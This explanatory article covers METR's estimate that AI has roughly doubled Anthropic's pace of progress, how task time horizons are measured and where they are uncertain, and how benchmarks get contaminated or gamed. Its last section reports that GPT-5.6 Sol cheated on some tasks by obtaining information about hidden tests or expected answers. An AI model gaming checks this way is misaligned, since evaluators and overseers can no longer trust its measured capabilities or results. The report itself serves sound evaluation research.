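METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering other evidence, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

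A claim that the slope changed is easier to defend than a claim that Claude is now twice as good. But saying that one year's progress equalled the previous two years' still assumes that an AECI point represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. The true acceleration is less than 1.9 if points near the top represent smaller improvements, and more if they represent larger ones.

A single jump could also look like a lasting acceleration. A company that normally gains 10 points a year and has one breakthrough worth 9 will gain 19 points that year, the same as a company whose normal rate has risen to 19. The following year, the first will gain 10 and the second 19. The newsletter thezvi argues that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise unchanged. Including unreleased models makes that explanation hard to maintain. According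 to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of them finished training between July and October 2026, well after Mythos appeared.

The unreleased models also explain why METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's published estimates. The system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated in September that progress had accelerated by a factor of at least 1.5, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's number is higher than the Haiku card's because METR had results from newer models. Both of Anthropic's estimates lie within METR's interval, so they don't contradict its figure.

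Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The uncertainty is much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, but a factor of two matters in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that July's models had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

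### The baseline and the role of AI

Acceleration here is the later growth rate divided by the earlier one, so an unusually slow earlier period makes it look larger. If Anthropic's true rate before October 2025 was 30% higher than the AECI estimate, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.9/1.3, or about 1.5. METR's list of the limits of its analysis includes reasons to think Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low.

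The estimate also depends on other choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may understate its progress at the time, which would make 1.9 too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the estimate based only on Anthropic's models could be more accurate.

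The 1.4 figure is also a reason for caution about applying METR's result to the whole industry. In Epoch AI's data to September 2026, the best public score on its index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Both findings can be true if Anthropic started behind its competitors, or if the acceleration appears mostly in models that companies haven't released.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration today, perhaps 80%, but considers this number very uncertain. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI the rate would have been 1.18, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. If the 80% is instead applied to the logarithm of the speedup, AI made progress 1.9^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast.

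The factor of 1.6 to 1.7 from AI is different from the uplift to Anthropic's staff. If computing power for experiments stays fixed, that factor corresponds under Greenblatt's rule to researchers who are 2.4 to 2.6 times as productive. This is close to the 2.5 that Kwa estimated from the growth in Anthropic's code. The agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation, since both calculations involve rough guesses.

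Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In its review of Anthropic's earlier staff survey, METR had objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions and the calibration.

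An earlier self-reported gain of 4 had met similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the number means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could do four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings. The author thought a gain that large very unlikely. By Greenblatt's rule, a true factor of 12 would make progress about 3.9 times as fast, which is far more than METR attributes to AI and outside the range METR considers likely.

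METR still considers the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. Its case also rests on ruling out other explanations. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but METR is confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

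The result surprised METR, whose staff had expected research to become harder as the easier discoveries ran out, and progress to depend heavily on the growth of compute. If so, a large acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in something else, such as research labour. Most of the METR staff on the project now believe that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, but some disagreement remains.

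### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, and they did. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. The published benchmark trend is probably not METR's main reason for believing its conclusion, so a flaw in the trend wouldn't necessarily refute the conclusion.

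Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is some evidence for those conclusions because he has seen the data, but he isn't an independent judge of his company's progress.

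More access might not have settled the question. METR says that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in this finding.

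METR also lists reasons it might be underestimating the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and automating more of the research could speed up progress further. AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the practical effects of new models.

The main reason to suspect an overestimate is that AECI consists of tasks that a computer or a language model can mark. Developers can train models directly on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, so progress on them may be faster than on work that is harder to judge. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts which extrapolate from capability indices greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, which is messier than benchmarks.

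METR's later tests give some support to this concern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results on skills that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests show that current models are weak at some tasks requiring judgement, but they don't measure how fast models are improving at them. Finding out whether Anthropic's progress has also doubled on such tasks would require scores on the same tasks for models from before and after October 2025.

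## Task time horizons and their doubling times

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Working time is a more familiar unit than points on a capability index, which mean little to anyone who doesn't know the index. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimates rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

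In METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. They added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

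### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first times skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on a set of tasks. Typically about four people attempt each task. An automatic scorer checks whether each attempt, by a person or an AI model, succeeded. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful human times, so if three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task's length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR had no valid human times for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

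METR then runs each model on every task, usually eight times, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)).

Here t is the length of the task and σ is the same logistic function that the capability index uses. METR estimates h and α separately for each model. When t = h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope α sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, we can also write the formula as

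P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^α].

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at 4-hour tasks. The odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, so

ln 4 = α(ln h − ln 15) and −ln 4 = α(ln h − ln 240).

Adding the two equations gives h = √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes. Subtracting them gives α = 2 ln 4 / ln 16 = 1. The model therefore has a 50% time horizon of one hour.

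The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/α).

For p = 80%, this gives 60 × 1/4 = 15 minutes, as expected. With the same h and a slope of 0.5, the 80% horizon would be under 4 minutes.

Real results never lie exactly on the curve, so METR chooses the h and α that make the observed successes and failures most likely. To reduce the influence of families of similar tasks, it also weights each task in a family of n by 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

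METR estimates the doubling time in a separate step, described in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, fits a straight line, and calculates the doubling time from the slope.

### What a horizon doesn't measure

A model's time horizon is the amount of human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate, according to a METR note by one of the original study's main authors. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people, and the calculation doesn't include the time they take.

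A company also can't safely hand a model every task shorter than its horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. If the curve in the example above still held at a 98% success rate, the model with a one-hour horizon would have a 98% horizon of 60 × 0.02/0.98, or about 1.2 minutes.

METR doesn't publish horizons for very high success rates because its data can't support them. According to METR's note, a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

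A time horizon also doesn't measure how much of a job a model can do. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a worker can start them without knowing an existing project. Most human projects that last months involve other people, but according to METR's note, its suite had no tasks that required repeated exchanges with a person. So it is unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job without a manager. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate, since the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents succeeded 46% of the time on real research tasks at OpenAI that would take a person two to four hours.

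Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. In some fields, human time hardly predicts which tasks a model can do, so a horizon has little meaning there. Nguyen and Fithian cite as examples METR's own results on understanding videos and a later study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of priced programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although the price should roughly reflect the hours of work. METR's note does not explain this.

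### Why a model's horizon is uncertain

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a published interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein on this: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it can do. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. None took more than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest, which left little evidence of where its limit was. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the suite couldn't reliably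 measure horizons above that.

Eight attempts at one task are much weaker evidence than single attempts at eight different tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If the attempts were independent, METR's curves imply that about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. In a March 2026 technical note, METR recalculated the horizons without the 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7. Almost all of the fall came from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. Opus 4.6 solved one of these tasks every time, while Opus 4.5 had never solved it. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects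 that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this kind of problem, in which a model has to make something run faster or score higher.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Averaging reduces the noise, and with four independent attempts, 80% of the averages should fall within a factor of about 1.6.

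Noise of this kind also biases the result. METR is likely to have overestimated the times of the tasks it recorded as longest, just as the fastest of fifty timed programs probably had a lucky run. A model that solves those tasks gets credit for longer tasks than it has done. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring how much the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The method suggests that correcting for the noise would cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a cut anywhere from 0% to 60%.

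When METR estimates how long tasks take people, it leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But someone who gives up after six hours still provides some evidence that the task takes more than six hours. Counting that evidence would increase the estimated task lengths and raise the horizons.

### The shape of the curve

When a model can do most of the available tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on the slope of the curve, α. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 4-hour tasks and METR has no longer tasks to test it on. Rearranging the formula gives h = 4 × 4^(1/α), so the same 80% success rate implies a horizon of 16 hours if α is 1 and 8 hours if α is 2.

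METR made an error of this kind and corrected it on 3 March 2026. Its fitting procedure included a penalty on large values of α, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The penalty raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and tended to lower those of the weakest. Removing it reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The logistic curve also implies that a capable model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models occasionally do. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR tested this by altering the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

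METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. The table shows how these and other changes would affect the estimates for recent models. The last row comes from *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026) on the forum LessWrong, and the rest come from METR's note.

| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
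|---|---|---|
| Remove the penalty on steep curves (March 2026) | down by up to 20% | generally up |
| Use another reasonable curve | down by up to 35% | up by up to 100% |
| Leave out public tasks | usually within 5–10%; down 40% for Opus 4.6 | down for most recent models |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | down 10–15% | less affected |
| Correct for noisy human times | down about 30% (0–60%) | up about 20% (0–50%) |
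| Count failed human attempts | up 28–47% | not given |

We can't multiply these effects, because some of the changes address the same problem. According to METR's note, most reasonable changes lower recent 50% horizons but leave them within the published intervals.

Giving every model the same slope seems clearly better than METR's standard method, which fits a separate slope for each model. METR found that a shared slope produced the best predictions for task families left out of the fitting, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it usually beats separate slopes. With so few tasks, estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

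### Why the doubling time is sturdier than the horizons

Many of these errors hardly affect the doubling time. Suppose that d months after some starting date, the best model's true horizon is

h(d) = h₀ × 2^(d/T),

where T is the doubling time. If every human time is wrong by the same factor c, every horizon becomes c × h(d). It still doubles every T months. For example, METR acknowledges that top engineers would be faster than the people it timed. If it had used engineers who were twice as fast on every task, all the horizons would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same.

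An error that grows with the length of the task does change the doubling time. Suppose METR records a task of true length t as c × t^k. The horizons then become

c × h(d)^k = c × h₀^k × 2^(kd/T),

and the measured doubling time is T/k. Suppose METR times one-minute tasks correctly but records 16-hour tasks as 32 hours, with the error growing steadily in between. Then k = ln 1,920 / ln 960, or 1.10. A true doubling time of 4 months would appear as 3.6.

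The effect is modest because the twofold error is spread over almost ten doublings. The same error matters more over a shorter range. If horizons rise from 4 to 16 hours in eight months, the true doubling time is 4 months. If METR times the 4-hour tasks correctly but records the 16-hour tasks as 32 hours, it will count three doublings instead of two and calculate a doubling time of 2.7 months.

METR encountered a similar problem when it calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. It again found an exponential trend, but with a shorter doubling time, which it attributed to how the benchmark's annotators had estimated the time tasks take.

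The wide interval for Opus 4.6 also matters less when the doubling time is measured over a long period. GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes and Opus 4.6's of 12 hours are about 7.5 doublings and 35 months apart, which gives a doubling time of 4.7 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon is 5 hours, the doubling time is 5.6 months, and if it is 66 hours, 3.5 months. So a 13-fold uncertainty in the horizon changes the doubling time by a factor of only 1.6. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 3 hours, came out only six months before Opus 4.6. If we start from GPT-5 instead, the same interval gives doubling times from 1.3 to 8.1 months.

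In a reanalysis of METR's data published on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler tested how errors in the human task times affect the results. METR treats each task's length as known exactly. ErnestScribbler instead carried the uncertainty in those lengths through to the horizons and the doubling time, allowing for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

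The horizons were less certain. Including the uncertainty in human times widened their intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. ErnestScribbler, who wrote the post under a pseudonym, says AI wrote practically all the code, but the code is public, so anyone can check it.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data needed to check. If they had, METR's recorded times for the harder tasks would be too short relative to those for the easier ones. In the formula above, k would be less than 1, and true horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

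Tom Cunningham of METR has raised a related concern, according to METR's note on the limits of its method. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated human completion times. If METR's experts consistently overestimated or underestimated these times, the acceleration it measured in 2025 could be too high or too low, and a longer run of data wouldn't remove the error.

### How the choice of period changes the doubling time

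METR's original study in March 2025 found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown a little over threefold a year. It also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons* points out that this suggestion relied on only six models.

With the larger suite and newer models of January 2026, METR's estimates depended strongly on the starting year.

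| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

These estimates come from one set of tasks and one method. METR made them before the March correction, which cut recent horizons more than older ones and so should make the estimated trends slightly slower.

A short period gives a better estimate of the current pace if progress has sped up. But it contains fewer models and a smaller range of horizons, so errors in individual models' measured horizons have more influence on the estimate. It is also easy to choose the starting date after looking at the chart, and the date that gives the steepest recent line may do so partly by chance.

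November's figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between January's estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. METR changed the tasks between the January and November estimates, so the difference doesn't show that progress has slowed. In January, METR attributed most of the changes in individual models' horizons to the new task suite and to random variation between runs.

The data also can't show whether the trend is a straight line. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable trends to the January data. All four fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

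METR has also tested the trend by calculating horizons from other benchmarks, and found similar patterns in several fields. A critic writing in the newsletter Transformer replies that this agreement proves little, because the other benchmarks share METR's problems. Many rely on annotators' guesses about human times, few resemble real work, and AI companies tune their models for all of them. The critic seems partly right. The agreement makes it less likely that the trend is a quirk of METR's tasks, but it can't rule out an error that affects all the benchmarks.

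### Does the exponential come from the scale?

A model's ability needn't grow at the same rate as its time horizon, even though hours have a true zero and so look like a better unit than index points. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that every measure of AI capability has a similar problem.

The exponential growth in time horizons may partly reflect how the time people need for a task grows with its difficulty. Suppose that each extra unit of difficulty doubles the time a task takes a person, and that models become able to handle three more units every year. Their horizons will then grow eightfold a year, even though their ability rises by the same amount each year. If each unit of difficulty instead added one hour, the same models' horizons would grow linearly, by three hours a year.

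Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks in METR's data was for 26 AI models, and compared this with how long the task took people. Over most of the range, difficulty rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time, as METR's formula assumes. But tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the models.

Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Suppose that most tenfold increases in task length add one unit of difficulty, but the step from 3 to 30 minutes adds only 0.2. A model series that improves by one unit a year would take about ten weeks to get from 3 to 30 minutes, and a year to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

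Nguyen and Fithian recalculated the horizons to allow for this. Their version predicted results on unseen tasks better than a shared-slope version of METR's method on all 12 measures they tried. The improvement was largest for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

METR's overall trend holds up surprisingly well. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into hours, and rescaled it to fit the same axes. The graph was almost identical to METR's. METR's formula assumes a straight line where the real relationship flattens out, so its horizons follow ability more closely than they follow human time. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may be accidentally measuring ability and reporting it in hours.

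The concern about the scale is therefore partly right. METR's chart shows exponential growth because estimated ability has risen fairly steadily and human time grows roughly exponentially with difficulty. A tenfold increase in a model's horizon doesn't necessarily mean the model is ten times as capable. The steady rise in ability also depends on using a logistic curve to estimate it, as it does in a capability index.

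METR's method doesn't create the exponential trend in time horizons. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so nothing in the calculation forces newer models to have longer ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. The choice of curve doesn't explain the trend either, because many other curves give the same result, as a reply in *How to game the METR plot* points out.

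METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR argued that this makes sense because AI agents often seem to have the skills for each step of a task but struggle to string many steps together. In its later note on the method's limits, METR accepted that individual horizons are imprecise. It defended the long-run slope as the most important result, because horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude and errors of a factor of 2 are small in comparison.

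That is a good defence of the long-run trend on software tasks, but it gives less support to claims about the latest model or about whether progress sped up in the last six months.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

The tasks that METR added in November extend the scale but make it harder to check. To time four people on a task that takes a month, METR would have to pay for four months of skilled work, and some of the people might fail. The new suite therefore has to rely more on estimated lengths. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising with the logarithm of human time on longer tasks. Horizons will shoot up if models reach another range of task lengths over which difficulty barely rises, and will appear to stall if they reach one over which it rises steeply.

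Earlier in 2026, a METR employee had already predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that METR might struggle to create tasks hard enough to measure AI agents. By February, agents had written a web browser and a compiler, well-specified jobs that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. The author doubted that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour software tasks by the end of the year.

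Developers can't easily train models for judgement tasks like METR's by rewarding correct answers, because success may be ill-defined or take a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* says the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

METR's results on designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments don't yet give a doubling time to compare with 3.6 months. No model designed a useful evaluation, so the scores are all zero and don't show whether newer models are getting closer. A person's speed is also a poor guide to the quality of their judgement, so measuring progress on such tasks in hours may not make sense. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has written sceptically about rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests. He wasn't surprised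 that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said that a fuller understanding will require much more work.

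## When tests become targets

AI companies advertise their models' benchmark scores and use them to choose between versions of a model during development, so they soon have an incentive to raise their scores on any test that people trust. The test's answers can get into the training data, developers can train their models on many similar tasks, or a model can satisfy the automatic checker without doing the task. These problems distort scores in different ways, and a fix for one often doesn't fix the others.

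### Answers in the training data

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of whether AI models could repair real software. It grew out of SWE-bench, released in 2023, which took its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is an issue that the project's developers had already resolved. The model is given a description of the issue and the code from before the repair, and has to write a change. The change passes if it satisfies hidden tests that the old code failed, without breaking anything that already worked.

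Many of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers checking each problem. In August 2024 it published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best score was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the test.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the problem description didn't. One test passed only if the fix included a new function with a particular name, which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%,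 the tests checked for work beyond what the description covered. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

These flaws were there from the start, so they aren't examples of Goodhart's law. They also understate a model's ability rather than exaggerate it, because a correct repair can still fail.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems before, which can inflate their scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning contained both the parameter and the later software version that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for memorized material. All three reproduced the original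 fix or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identifier. OpenAI published examples instead of a count, so it's unclear how many of the 500 problems each model had seen.

Together, the two errors make a score hard to interpret. The auditors found flaws in 82 problems, about a sixth of the benchmark. If the other 418 are sound, a model that scores 80%, or 400 problems, could have solved 96% of the sound problems and none of the flawed ones. But if it solved 31 flawed problems from memory, it solved only 369 sound ones, or 88%. Those 31 problems would add 6.2 percentage points to its score, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months.

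This can happen without anyone cheating. The repairs are public, and companies train on public code because it is useful. Competition can make it worse. A developer who tries several training datasets and keeps the one that gives the best SWE-bench score may be choosing the one that contains the most answers.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. When OpenAI had questioned models about the Pro tasks, it had found fewer and milder signs that they had seen the tasks before, and no model had reproduced a complete repair word for word. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, less than five months after making it.

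By then the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two checks of the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

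If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could honestly score more than 70%, yet the best one scored 80.3%. This is partly because some broken tests are too lenient. The engineers thought the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was a weak test that let incomplete work pass. That leaves about 25% of the tasks with faults that should make correct work fail, so the limit should be about 75%. The best model must have passed some of these tasks too. It may have guessed what the tests checked for or seen the answers, or the tasks may have been easier to pass than the engineers thought.

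OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tests from scratch. Private tasks are less likely to leak, but they cost more to produce, and outsiders will find it harder to check them for flaws like those OpenAI found in the public ones.

### Training on similar tasks

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones. Tasks that a computer can mark are the easiest to reward in training and to turn into benchmarks, so models get the most practice at the kind of work benchmarks measure.

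A critic on the forum LessWrong applied this argument to METR's time horizons. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. Most were security puzzles or machine-learning jobs. Their descriptions were public, and a company could easily make or buy training tasks on the same topics. METR's chart would then measure progress on the skills that companies were working hardest to improve. The critic didn't accuse anyone of aiming at the chart, since companies had other reasons to train on these skills.

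The critic's example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It succeeded at about 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, but METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. It had failed every task of two to four hours, which lowered the fitted curve. There were only six of those longer tasks, mostly security puzzles, and the critic suspected that Anthropic had been cautious about training on security.

One of the replies suggests a way to estimate how much a few tasks matter. If tasks are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of length, a model's horizon depends almost entirely on how many it solves. Fourteen tasks between one and four hours long is seven per doubling of length, so each extra task solved lengthens the horizon by about 10% (a factor of 2^(1/7)). If horizons double every four months, one extra task looks like two and a half weeks of progress.

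The critic is right to be wary of comparisons between individual models, but the seven and a half doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are far more than a few convenient security puzzles could explain.

The critic also suspected that longer tasks looked harder for models only because METR's data included many tasks of under a minute. A reader repeated the analysis without the very short tasks and found that success fell with length at almost the same rate. But length then explained only about half of the variation in success, down from 83%. Something else, perhaps the topic, must account for much of the rest, which partly supports the critic's main argument.

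When METR removed its public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. This check can reveal leaked answers, but it can't show whether training on similar tasks also raised the score, because the private tasks may be just as close to those that companies train on. A better check would use work that nobody can mark automatically.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes one attempt, in which researchers asked the writers of two unpublished AI papers for their main questions, then gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The writers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They also stopped after spending less than half of their budget for using AI models.

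Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The experiment also can't show that training on checkable tasks has widened the gap. Models may always have been this much worse at open-ended research, and researchers would have to repeat the experiment with later models to find out.

### Passing the check without doing the task

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depended on how METR treated the attempts in which it caught the model cheating.

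| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

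The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about 4.6 doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that is more than 16 months of progress.

How cheating is scored can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if we leave those four tasks out and 70% if cheating counts as success. To know its true ability, we would have to know how many of the four it could have solved without cheating. Leaving them out assumes the model would have solved the same share of them as of the other six, but a model may be most likely to cheat on tasks it can't do.

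METR's usual method is a sensible measure of how often the model does what someone asked, but it may understate what the model could do if it had no way to cheat. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating was especially uninformative for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

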